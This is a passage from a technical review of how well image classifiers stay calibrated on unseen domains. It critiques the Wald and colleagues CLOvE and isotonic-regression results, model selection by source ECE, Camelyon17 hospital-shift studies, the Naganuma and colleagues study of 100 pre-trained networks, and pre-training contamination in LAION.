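The tumour rates can also differ when the network uses no spurious feature. Suppose the patches with a score of 0.9 are a mixture of clear cases, which always contain tumour, and ambiguous ones, of which 80% do. If clear cases make up a quarter of the mixture at the first hospital and three quarters at the second, the rates are again 85% and 95%. The network gives both kinds of patch the same score, and the hospitals differ only in the proportion of each. Unequal rates therefore suggest but don't prove that the network uses a spurious feature such as a technician's mark.

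### Lemma 1 and its limits

Let f(x) be the tumour probability that the network gives to patch x, and y the true label (1 for tumour, 0 for normal). Wald and colleagues call f invariant if each score α has the same tumour rate at every training hospital:

$$P(y=1\mid f(x)=\alpha,\ \text{hospital } e) = r(\alpha)\quad\text{for every training hospital } e$$

Here r(α) is the shared rate, which doesn't depend on the hospital. Calibration at every training hospital is a stricter condition, because r(α) must also equal α. Lemma 1 states how the two are related:

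- If f is calibrated at every training hospital, it is invariant.
- If f is invariant, some function g turns its scores into ones that are calibrated at every training hospital, without raising the mean squared error at any of them.

The first part follows from the definitions. The second part uses g to replace each score with the tumour rate that all hospitals share at that score. For example, if the tumour rate among patches scored 0.9 is 0.7 at every hospital, g changes 0.9 to 0.7.

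The lemma doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that gave every Camelyon17 patch a probability of 0.5 would be calibrated at every hospital. The lemma also covers only the training hospitals. A network calibrated at several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patches, but patches from a fifth hospital with its own stain aren't such a mixture.

### How many hospitals the theorem needs

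Wald and colleagues analyse a simplified case to draw conclusions about new domains. Within each class, the features are Gaussian. Some features have the same distribution in every domain, while the spurious ones have a mean and covariance that depend on the domain. The linear classifier converts a weighted sum s of the features into a probability.

If the two classes are equally common, and s has mean m in tumour patches, mean −m in normal patches and variance v in both, the odds of tumour are

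$$\log\frac{P(\text{tumour}\mid s)}{P(\text{normal}\mid s)} = \frac{2\,m\,s}{v}$$

A given s therefore means the same at every hospital only if m/v is the same at every hospital.

As an example, take a classifier that adds two independent features. Cell shape has a mean of 1 in tumour patches and −1 in normal ones, with a variance of 1, at every hospital. The stain's relation to tumour varies:

| Hospital | Mean of stain in tumour patches | Variance of stain | m | v | m/v | Tumour rate at s = 1.1 |
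|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 90% |

With A and C as the training hospitals, this classifier can be calibrated at both even though it uses the stain. It is overconfident at B, where the stain carries no information, so adding B to the training hospitals exposes the problem.

Theorem 1 gives a number of domains sufficient to rule out such coincidences. If there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, and the domains are in general position, any linear classifier that is calibrated on all of them gives the spurious features a weight of zero. The classifier is then calibrated on every other domain of this type. General position excludes special combinations of means and covariances that would practically never arise by chance.

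Wald and colleagues' split of Camelyon17 has four training hospitals, so the theorem covers only one spurious feature. If the spurious features are uncorrelated and share one variance within each domain, the required number of training domains falls to the number of spurious features plus two, and four hospitals would cover two features. Stain colour alone could easily involve more than two. The theorem also assumes exact calibration, unlimited data and a model that is linear in its input, which a deep network isn't. Wald and colleagues regard the theory more as a motivation for their methods than as a full justification.

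### Isotonic regression

Their simplest method fits one correction to validation patches pooled from all training hospitals. Isotonic regression looks for the non-decreasing function z that brings the scores closest to the labels:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(z(f_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The method replaces each score with the tumour rate among patches that have that score. If a higher score has a lower rate than the score below it, the method merges the two groups. The table shows an example with 100 patches at each of four scores.

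| Original score | Tumour rate | Score after isotonic regression | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 35% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The network classifies patches with a score of 0.6 as tumour, but only a quarter of them contain tumour. Isotonic regression lowers their score to 0.30, which changes the prediction to "normal". This raises accuracy over the 400 patches from 67.5% to 80%. Temperature scaling cannot change these predictions, because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it.

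With two classes, isotonic regression affects accuracy only by moving the threshold between "normal" and "tumour", here from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the fitted function is non-decreasing, it can't reverse the order of two patches when the network ranks a normal patch above a tumour patch.

A network can be calibrated on pooled patches and miscalibrated at each hospital, as in the first example. Wald and colleagues therefore also test a version that minimises the error at the worst training hospital:

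$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i})-y_i\bigr)^2$$

where N_e is the number of validation patches from hospital e. This doesn't solve the problem either, because both hospitals still share one function. If a score of 0.9 means 85% at one hospital and 95% at the other, and all patches have that score, the pooled version leaves it at 0.9. The worst-hospital version changes it to 0.85. It fits the first hospital exactly and ignores the second, because squared error is higher where the outcome is less certain. By Lemma 1, a shared correction can calibrate every hospital only if the network was already invariant.

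### CLOvE, a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital

To change what the scores depend on, Wald and colleagues have to retrain part of the network. Their training penalty, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), adds up a measure of miscalibration from each training hospital:

$$r_{\text{CLOvE}} = \sum_{e}\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j\in D_e}(c_i-\hat p_i)(c_j-\hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i,\hat p_j)$$

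Here D_e is the set of m_e patches from hospital e, p̂ᵢ is the confidence on patch i, and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. The kernel k gives more weight to pairs of patches with similar confidence:

$$k(\hat p_i,\hat p_j) = \exp\bigl(-2.5\,(\hat p_i-\hat p_j)^2\bigr)$$

If all patches at a hospital have the same confidence, the hospital's part of the penalty is the squared difference between confidence and accuracy. In the example with rates of 85% and 95%, each hospital contributes 0.05², for a total of 0.005. If the patches were pooled, the two differences would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

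The kernel groups patches with similar confidence, as the bins do in the ECE, but it has no sharp edges, so training can reduce the penalty in small steps. It is wide enough that two patches with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 still get a weight of 0.80, so overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another can largely cancel out. The penalty reaches zero only when both disappear, but it does little to make training remove errors of this kind.

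Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the penalty. The classification loss is essential because a network that always outputs 0.5 has zero penalty.

CLOvE's penalty also differs slightly from the theory, because it uses the confidence in whichever class the network predicts, while Lemma 1 is about the tumour probability. In the earlier example of a stain that makes all tissue look more like tumour, confidence still matches accuracy, so the penalty would be zero.

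### Accuracy at the fifth hospital

Wald and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on patches from four hospitals using ordinary training (ERM), DeepCORAL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). DeepCORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The researchers ran each combination of training and calibration with four random seeds. The table gives accuracy at the fifth hospital in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets.

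| Training | No calibration | Pooled isotonic | Worst-hospital isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.66 (14.4) | 71.23 (8.9) | 71.22 (8.6) | 75.75 (4.9) |
| DeepCORAL | 72.44 (4.4) | 75.97 (5.4) | 76.80 (6.5) | 79.96 (3.9) |
| IRM | 70.87 (6.8) | 73.25 (6.6) | 73.40 (6.9) | 73.95 (6.1) |

CLOvE has the highest average in every row, and the worst-hospital version of isotonic regression is at most 0.83 points better than the pooled version. But accuracy varies very widely between seeds. Two ERM runs near 54% and two near 79% would give almost exactly the mean and standard deviation in the table. A nine-point improvement could then come mainly from higher accuracy on two failed runs.

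Dividing each standard deviation by two, the square root of the number of runs, gives the standard error of the mean and allows a rough comparison. If the runs are treated as independent, CLOvE's advantage over no calibration is 9.1 points with a standard error of 7.6 for ERM, 7.5 with a standard error of 2.9 for DeepCORAL, and 3.1 with a standard error of 4.6 for IRM. Only the DeepCORAL result stands out clearly from chance. Because calibration starts from the same trained networks, comparing results seed by seed might show more consistent gains, but the separate standard deviations aren't enough to do that.

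The results on FMoW, the satellite images, are much less noisy. This table shows accuracy in the worst region.

| Training | No calibration | Pooled isotonic | Worst-region isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.63 (1.6) | 33.09 (2.1) | 37.19 (3.5) | 44.16 (1.8) |
| DeepCORAL | 31.73 (1.0) | 31.75 (1.0) | 33.86 (1.6) | 40.05 (0.9) |
| IRM | 31.33 (1.2) | 31.81 (1.6) | 34.41 (1.5) | 42.24 (1.4) |

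Here CLOvE adds 8 to 12 points, many times the standard error. The split that Wald and colleagues list is by year, not by region, although they call the worst region "unseen". The starting accuracy of 32.63% is also close to the 32.3% that Koh and colleagues found for Africa. The test therefore seems to measure accuracy in later years for a region already seen in training.

Extra training may explain part of the gains on both datasets. After training the original network, Wald and colleagues used 60,000 further labelled patches for calibration on Camelyon17, 15,000 from each of the four hospitals. For CLOvE, they used these patches to train new final layers, including three hidden layers. They didn't train the uncalibrated network on these patches. The comparison also doesn't include the same new layers trained on the same patches without the penalty, which would show how much the penalty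 contributes. For FMoW, they list one validation set from the training years and another from 2013–2016, but don't say which they used for calibration. If they used the later one, CLOvE had also learned from images closer in time to the test images.

These tables report accuracy on the target, not ECE, so they don't show whether CLOvE calibrates a network at the new hospital. A network that is calibrated and 97% accurate at the training hospitals has a mean confidence of 97% there. If its accuracy is 80% at the new hospital, its mean confidence would have to fall by 17 points to stay calibrated, and the CLOvE penalty doesn't ensure that it will.

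### Choosing models by their source ECE

Wald and colleagues also propose using calibration to choose among trained networks. They first recalibrate each candidate with isotonic regression, so that miscalibration this step can fix doesn't count against it. They then choose the candidate with the lowest average ECE over the source domains, considering only those whose accuracy on source validation images exceeds a chosen minimum.

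They tested the idea on Colored MNIST, in which the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. In one common setup, colour predicts it correctly 90% of the time in the first source domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the target. A network that uses only colour and gives every prediction a confidence of 85% has an ECE of 5% in each source domain. One that uses only shape can have an ECE of zero in both. Choosing the network with the lower ECE would therefore select the one that uses shape, even though colour gives higher accuracy in the source domains (85% compared with 75%).

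Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE, varying the settings. Average source ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with target accuracy, so networks that were better calibrated on the source domains tended to be more accurate on the target. IRM's training penalty had a weaker correlation with target accuracy, −0.59.

When Wald and colleagues chose a network by source accuracy alone, it had 85.43% accuracy on the source and 10.96% on the target. The ECE rule's results depended heavily on the minimum accuracy. With a minimum just below 75%, the rule found networks with an average target accuracy of 64.98%. With a minimum above 75%, target accuracy dropped sharply, because no network that relies only on shape can reach that minimum. Someone with a real dataset wouldn't know where this limit lies.

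Colored MNIST also suits the rule because colour predicts the label more reliably in one source domain than in the other. If colour predicted the label 85% of the time in both, a network that used only colour would be calibrated in both, and the rule would not reject it. The same problem could arise on Camelyon17 if four hospitals used similar stains.

Wald and colleagues plot accuracy at Camelyon17's fifth hospital against average ECE at the training hospitals. Better source calibration tends to go with higher accuracy. Where isotonic regression barely improved accuracy, it often barely improved source calibration too, most visibly with IRM. But the plot includes networks before and after calibration, and CLOvE is designed to lower source ECE and also trains on extra patches. The trend therefore doesn't show that you could use source ECE to pick the best of several ordinarily trained networks.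 It also comes from a single test hospital.

Liu's (2022) bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*, provides a small independent check. Liu generated three artificial datasets of the kind in Theorem 1 and trained 400 small neural networks on each, varying only their random starting points.

| Dataset | Training domains | Spurious features | Correlation of source ECE with accuracy on unseen domains | Correlation of source accuracy with accuracy on unseen domains |
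|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | −0.84 | 0.37 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −0.64 | 0.37 |
| C | 10 | 7 | −0.70 | 0.31 |

Source ECE was a better guide than source accuracy each time, even though none of the datasets has as many domains as the theorem requires. The correlations were nearly as strong after Liu corrected for source accuracy. Still, the data follow the theory's assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about tissue slides.

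Liu also tested pooled isotonic regression on 200 artificial datasets, each with four training domains. Average accuracy on unseen domains rose by 3.2 points for logistic regression, 2.1 for a linear support vector machine, 1.5 for a neural network and 0.5 for AdaBoost. The changes for decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes could have been due to chance. For logistic regression, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, rose by 0.038. Isotonic regression applies a non-decreasing function to the scores, which can change AUROC only by creating ties, so a rise this large suggests that the software did more than correct the scores. By default, the scikit-learn routine Liu used also retrains the classifier on several subsets and averages the results, which could explain the rise.

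On real images, the evidence for the selection rule is weaker. Liu and colleagues (a different Liu) based the selection method described in the previous section on Wald and colleagues' rule, but didn't test it on Camelyon17. Its gain of 0.21 points in target accuracy on Office-Home and Terra Incognita could have been due to chance. On PACS, accuracy fell from 80.73% to 80.55%. When they ranked the versions by source ECE alone, with the same limit on accuracy, it fell to 80.24%.

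The small improvement in target calibration also disappeared when an ordinary source-only temperature was added. In a separate study on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, ECE after temperature scaling was 5.00% with the usual choice by accuracy and 4.99% with the new rule, but NLL was slightly worse with the new rule (1.969 vs. 1.950). These ECE percentages again come from squared gaps, so they aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

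The two sets of results can be consistent, because Liu and colleagues considered only versions within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy. On Colored MNIST, that limit would have excluded every network that relied on shape. They also chose among versions from one training run, which probably rely on much the same features. A wider choice might reveal larger differences, but it would also include networks that are well calibrated but inaccurate.

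Liu and colleagues prove that no rule using only source data can find the most accurate version for every possible target. If two versions disagree about some image, each is more accurate than the other on some possible target. Any advantage of source ECE therefore depends on new hospitals differing from the training hospitals much as the training hospitals differ from one another.

### ECE measured at new hospitals

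A network can do much worse at new hospitals than its accuracy at the training hospitals suggests. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained on the three WILDS training hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two other hospitals. If its mean confidence had stayed at 96.6%, its ECE at those two hospitals would have been at least 17.9% and 29.3%.

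Studies report very different ECE values at a new hospital. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, had an ECE of about 12% to 16% without FGR. Naganuma and colleagues held out a hospital of their own choice and report ECE close to zero and accuracy above 90% for all their networks.

Networks that classify tissue without any training on Camelyon17 fall in a similar range to Zhang and colleagues' networks. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tests three that learned from images and text, at one held-out hospital. The study's methods may refuse to classify some patches, and these figures are for a method that refused none:

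| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 62.1 | 15.4 |
| PubMedCLIP | 50.2 | 12.6 |
| CLIP | 42.6 | 12.0 |

The least accurate network has the lowest ECE. CLIP did worse than guessing, but its ECE was 12.0%, so its mean confidence can't have been above 54.6%. A network with little confidence in any of its predictions can therefore have an ECE similar to that of a much more accurate one, so target ECE alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

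Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on many tissue images, usually without labels, so that others can reuse their features. *SCALE* (2026) states that researchers almost never report how well such models are calibrated. It tested eight models and found much higher calibration error on images that pathologists disagreed about. Camelyon17 patches at the edge of a tumour might show the same pattern. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark that does report calibration, found that some models whose features distinguish tissue types well were no better calibrated.

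The most detailed results for Camelyon17 come from Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*. Koyun took 20,000 patches from each of the five hospitals, half of them tumour, and computed features with seven pathology models and CLIP. For each of these eight networks, Koyun trained a logistic regression on the features from one hospital and tested it on each of the others, giving 20 train-test pairs. Koyun repeated this for every pair with six amounts of training data, from 140 to 14,000 patches, and three seeds. Koyun computed ECE from the tumour probability, so it also detects errors that favour one class.

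With all the training patches, average AUROC at the new hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, the best pathology model. Most of these classifiers ranked patches from a new hospital almost perfectly. Their calibration varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points for ECE averaged by test hospital, compared with only 0.008 for AUROC. Averaged by training hospital, ECE had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the choice of new hospital affected calibration about twice as much as the choice of training hospital. The larger variation in ECE than in AUROC suggests that a new stain or scanner often shifts the scores but barely changes their order, an error that a different threshold could correct.

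Increasing the number of training patches from 140 to 14,000 lowered ECE at the new hospital by 14.9 points on average and raised it in only 10 of the 160 combinations of network and hospital pair. Eight of those ten involved CLIP, which had the lowest AUROC. A likely explanation is that logistic regression with Koyun's fixed settings is underconfident when it has few examples and becomes more confident as it gets more. The added confidence is justified if the classifier works well at the new hospital, but otherwise the classifier becomes overconfident.

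Koyun found that the same pattern was stronger when the training and test labels meant different things, for example when a classifier trained on bowel polyps had to recognise tumour in lymph nodes. In those tests, ECE rose with more training data in 28 of 32 combinations. Across both kinds of test, ECE usually rose with more data when AUROC was below about 0.85 and fell when AUROC was higher. Within Camelyon17, the evidence for this limit comes only from CLIP.

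A temperature fitted at the training hospital raised ECE at the new hospital in 16% of cases on Camelyon17, compared with 61% when the meaning of the labels changed. Koyun fitted the temperature on patches from the same slides as the training patches, which tends to make it too low. Using separate slides would have caused a different problem, with the share of tumour patches ranging from 0.1% to 83% between the parts of the data. ECE also depends on how strongly the logistic regression is regularised. On three other datasets, changing this setting mostly preserved the networks' ranking by AUROC but completely changed their ranking by ECE measured before temperature scaling.

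## Calibration error across 100 pre-trained models

Most of the experiments so far keep the network fixed and change how it is trained or calibrated. Naganuma and colleagues instead fine-tuned many pre-trained networks in the same way and measured accuracy and ECE on an unseen domain, to see how much the results depend on the starting network. The study dates from 2023, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

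### The networks and the test

The networks have between 3 million and 631 million parameters, and nearly all come from timm, a public library of image classifiers. They include 30 EfficientNets, 25 ResNets, 13 vision transformers (ViTs), 12 RegNets, 11 ConvNeXts, four VGGs and two MLP-Mixers. The remaining three are CLIP networks, which classified images without fine-tuning, so the main results use only the other 97.

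Most of the 97 models had trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and just over a million images. Fourteen had also trained on larger versions with 12 to 14 million images. Six EfficientNets had used JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images.

Naganuma and colleagues held out one domain of each dataset: art paintings in PACS, art in Office-Home, clipart in DomainNet and VOC2007 in VLCS. They fine-tuned each network on the other domains for 5,000 steps, trying eight learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains, so they didn't use labels from the held-out domain to choose it. The experiments took over 120,000 GPU hours in total.

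They also repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and reported the results for seven networks. The standard deviation of target accuracy was mostly below 1 point but reached 2 points for two ResNets on VLCS. These figures are for accuracy, so they don't show how much ECE varies between runs.

### A better network or a better algorithm

Naganuma and colleagues compared their best networks' results with those Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained in DomainBed with a ResNet-50. The best network was a ViT-Base on VLCS and a ViT-Large on the other three datasets, both pre-trained on 14 million images. The table shows percentage accuracy on the held-out domain.

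| Target | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best network, ERM | Gain from algorithm | Gain from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: art painting | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Office-Home: art | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 | 2.0 | 24.7 |
| DomainNet: clipart | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| VLCS: VOC2007 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

Both gains are relative to ERM with a ResNet-50. Naganuma and colleagues highlight a 22.7-point gain on Office-Home, but they measure it relative to the best algorithm.

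The comparison gives ViT-Large more resources than ResNet-50, with about 12 times as many parameters and about ten times as many pre-training images. Someone who can run the larger network should still use it, since no algorithm came close to the same gain with a ResNet-50.

### How ECE changes with size and pre-training data

ECE on the held-out domain fell roughly in a straight line when Naganuma and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of parameters N:

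$$\mathrm{ECE} \approx a - b\,\log_{10} N$$

With such a relation, going from 6 million to 60 million parameters lowers ECE by about as many points as going from 60 million to 600 million. The line can't continue indefinitely, because ECE can't fall below zero. Naganuma and colleagues show ECE only in plots and give no value for the slope b. They call the pattern a sign of a scaling law, which is generous for a trend that covers little more than a hundredfold range of parameter counts.

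Larger pre-training sets also lowered ECE. The best evidence comes from ConvNeXts and ViTs with the same design but different pre-training data. An error measure with equally filled bins gave almost the same values as ordinary ECE.

Several families depart from the trend:

- VGGs have 133 to 144 million parameters, more than most of the other networks, but don't have the high accuracy and low ECE of other large networks. They are an old design and classify only 69% to 72% of ImageNet images correctly.
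- MLP-Mixers don't follow it either. The larger of the two has 208 million parameters and is less accurate on ImageNet than the smaller one (72.1% compared with 76.6%).
- EfficientNets do worse on new domains than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, in both accuracy and calibration. An automated search chose their components to maximise validation accuracy, and Naganuma and colleagues suspect that this fitted the design too closely to ImageNet.

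A newer training recipe called A1 raises a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 81.2%. But after fine-tuning, ResNets trained with A1 or one of two related recipes were often less accurate on new domains than the original ResNets, and their ECE wasn't consistently lower.

The effect of weight decay is unclear. In one appendix, Naganuma and colleagues say stronger weight decay improved calibration but lowered accuracy on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. In another, they say the same ECE plot shows no clear trend.

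### Size, architecture and data vary together

The larger networks in the study also tend to have newer designs and more pre-training data. Of the networks with supervised pre-training (on labelled images), all three with more than 200 million parameters used the larger ImageNet sets. The trend across all networks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The seven networks with repeated runs make a fairer comparison because all were trained only on ImageNet-1k. The table gives their average accuracy on Office-Home in per cent. The last column is the difference between source and target accuracy.

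| Network | Parameters (millions) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy (art) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 | 90.2 | 63.9 | 26.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 89.0 | 60.5 | 28.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 89.5 | 64.9 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 50 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 90.0 | 65.4 | 24.6 |
| ViT-Base | 87 | 90.9 | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 | 92.4 | 77.2 | 15.2 |

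Within each family, the larger network is more accurate on the target. But ConvNeXt-Small is only 1.1 points less accurate than ConvNeXt-Base, and it is 10.7 points more accurate than ResNet-152, which has more parameters. Design and training recipe therefore matter more than size in this comparison. On VLCS, size makes little difference among the ResNets, whose target accuracies are all between 72.7% and 73.9%.

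The number of networks also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More than half of the 97 are EfficientNets or ResNets, and many of these share a design and differ only in their pre-training.

### How much of the fall in ECE comes from accuracy

A more accurate network can have a lower ECE without its confidence being a better guide to which predictions are wrong. Suppose each network's mean confidence equals its source accuracy and stays the same on the target. The last column of the table then gives the lowest ECE the network can have. It falls from 28.5% for ResNet-50 to 15.2% for ConvNeXt-Base, although neither network becomes less confident on the new domain. In practice confidence falls somewhat, so the true values are probably lower.

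ViT-Large, one of the most accurate networks, was wrong on 12.6% of the art images in Office-Home, so its ECE would have been 12.6% even if it had been completely certain of every prediction. An equally certain ResNet-50 would have had an ECE of 37.3%.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration. For EfficientNets, stronger data augmentation and the extra images from JFT improved accuracy on new domains but didn't always lower ECE. One could separate gains in accuracy from gains in calibration by comparing networks of different sizes with equal target accuracy, or by fitting a temperature on source images before measuring ECE. Naganuma and colleagues report neither comparison, so a large network might lose much of its advantage once a smaller one has been calibrated.

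They suggest that larger networks are better calibrated because they rely more on features that mean the same thing in every domain, and cite Wald and colleagues' theory. But that theory is about calibration on several training domains at once. A low ECE on one target domain doesn't meet its condition, and could simply result from high accuracy.

Naganuma and colleagues also prove that ECE approaches zero if a network has unlimited data and its cross-entropy loss (the NLL) is close to zero. A network with an average loss near zero gives almost every true class a probability near one, so it is nearly always right and nearly certain, and its ECE has to be small. The proof also assumes that training and test images have the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to a new domain.

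### One held-out domain per dataset

In DomainNet, the held-out domain, clipart, was easier than the source domains. All seven networks in the repeated runs were more accurate on clipart than on source validation images. ResNet-50, for example, reached 57.0% on clipart and 52.1% on the source images, which include infographics and quickdraw drawings. The DomainNet result therefore doesn't show how large networks behave when accuracy drops on a new domain.

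Naganuma and colleagues repeated the test with the other domains of PACS and Office-Home, and found similar trends except on photos in PACS and product images in Office-Home. On product images, the largest ConvNeXt did worse than smaller ones. They attribute this to accuracy that was already close to its maximum, which leaves little room for a larger network to improve. They also found similar trends at one camera location in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs. These checks make it unlikely that the trend is limited to paintings, but they don't include infographics or quickdraw as targets.

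### The contrast with results on familiar data

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were worse calibrated than older ones. Their 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet-5, a small early network, but much more overconfident. Naganuma and colleagues say their result overturns this pattern for new domains.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Guo and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and tested them on images from the same distribution. Naganuma and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and measured ECE on a domain absent from fine-tuning, where accuracy varies far more between networks. In the Office-Home table, source accuracy varies by 3.5 points and target accuracy by 16.7. A larger network could therefore be more overconfident than a smaller one on images from the training distribution and still have a lower ECE on an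 unseen domain.

### Camelyon17 and CLIP

Naganuma and colleagues saw a slight advantage for larger networks on Camelyon17, but all the networks had such high accuracy and low ECE that the results hardly distinguish them. Their rule was to hold out the first domain listed, which makes hospital 1 the test hospital. Hospital 1 may be easy, unlike the distinctive test hospital in WILDS, so the result is little evidence of how size affects calibration when a new stain causes many errors.

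For CLIP, by contrast, ECE rose with the size of the image encoder. Naganuma and colleagues tested three versions on four datasets, with encoders of 38, 56 and 88 million parameters. Their accuracy was close to that of the fine-tuned networks. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, particularly as the largest is a ViT and the other two are ResNets. All three also used the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name for every domain, including drawings, which may have affected their confidence.

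### Drawings in the pre-training data

Naganuma and colleagues excluded CLIP and networks pre-trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, from their main results because the pre-training images might include the styles used for testing. Sketches, for example, are not an unseen domain for a network pre-trained on millions of them, even if they are held out of fine-tuning.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how many renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, LAION and ImageNet-1k contain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. In a version of LAION with about 200 million images, between 7.9% and 13.9% were renditions. The lower figure, about 16 million images, counts only those on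 which the classifier was very confident. In ImageNet-1k, the share was between 0.4% and 1.2%, or about 5,000 to 15,000 images.

To see how much these images matter, they trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The tests on renditions include five DomainNet domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quickdraw and sketches.

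| Pre-training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was about as accurate as before on natural images but only about half as accurate on renditions. Most of its apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen them. Removing near-copies of the test images isn't enough to keep those styles out of the training data. An earlier study did this and found that CLIP still performed well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

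These results are for accuracy, but they also matter for calibration, because CLIP's low ECE on a style it has seen doesn't show that it would lower its confidence enough on an unseen one.

The problem may also affect the ImageNet networks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't measure the share of renditions in the larger ImageNet sets, but if it matches that of ImageNet-1k, their 14 million images include roughly 56,000 to 165,000 renditions, about 11 times as many as ImageNet-1k. Networks with more pre-training data could then have a lower ECE on paintings and clipart partly because that data included more images in these styles.

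The DomainNet domains also overlap. The same classifiers labelled 14.0% of the images in its painting domain as natural images and 7.6% of those in its real domain as renditions. The training data from the other five domains therefore includes some paintings even when painting is the target domain.

### Protocols that take pre-training into account

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found exact copies of some target images in LAION-400M. They also found that the nearest neighbours of PACS domains in LAION were closer to the target domain than the source domains were. This is partly a result of the method, since the search selects the LAION images that look most like PACS.

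Having seen similar pictures turned out to be a weak predictor of accuracy. When Teterwak and colleagues divided the PACS images by similarity to their nearest neighbour in LAION, accuracy was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the others. A better predictor was how well the pre-trained CLIP network already matched an image with the name of its class. It turns both into lists of numbers, u for the image and v for the text, and their alignment is

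$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They propose splitting each target domain at an alignment of 0.21 and reporting the two parts separately. They discard images below 0.15, where many labels are wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contains the class name as text. The table gives percentage accuracy for high-alignment and low-alignment images, averaged over the target domains. All four rows use the same CLIP design. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the network close to its pre-trained state. The last row is a reference network that also trained on labelled target images.

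| Network | PACS, high | PACS, low | Office-Home, high | Office-Home, low | DomainNet, high | DomainNet, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 98.5 | 81.4 | 88.9 | 48.1 | 74.9 | 26.3 |
| ERM | 87.1 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 42.9 | 63.1 | 22.3 |
| CLIPood | 97.7 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 63.9 | 78.9 | 33.9 |
| Trained on the target too | 97.8 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 61.9 | 81.6 | 48.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP less accurate in every column, so the choice of algorithm matters much more here than it did with a ResNet-50. This is mainly because a good algorithm preserves what the network learned in pre-training. On the well-aligned PACS images, even CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones.

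An image may have low alignment because it was absent from pre-training, because the object is small or hard to recognise, or because the label is wrong. Even the network trained on the target classified only 61.9% of the poorly aligned Office-Home images correctly. Teterwak and colleagues also checked samples with an alignment between 0.15 and 0.20, which their split keeps, and found wrong labels on 12% of those from Office-Home and 11% of those from DomainNet.

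These wrong labels would also distort ECE. Another obstacle is that the poorly aligned part of PACS has only 1,065 images, or about 27 per bin if they were spread evenly over four target domains and ten confidence bins.

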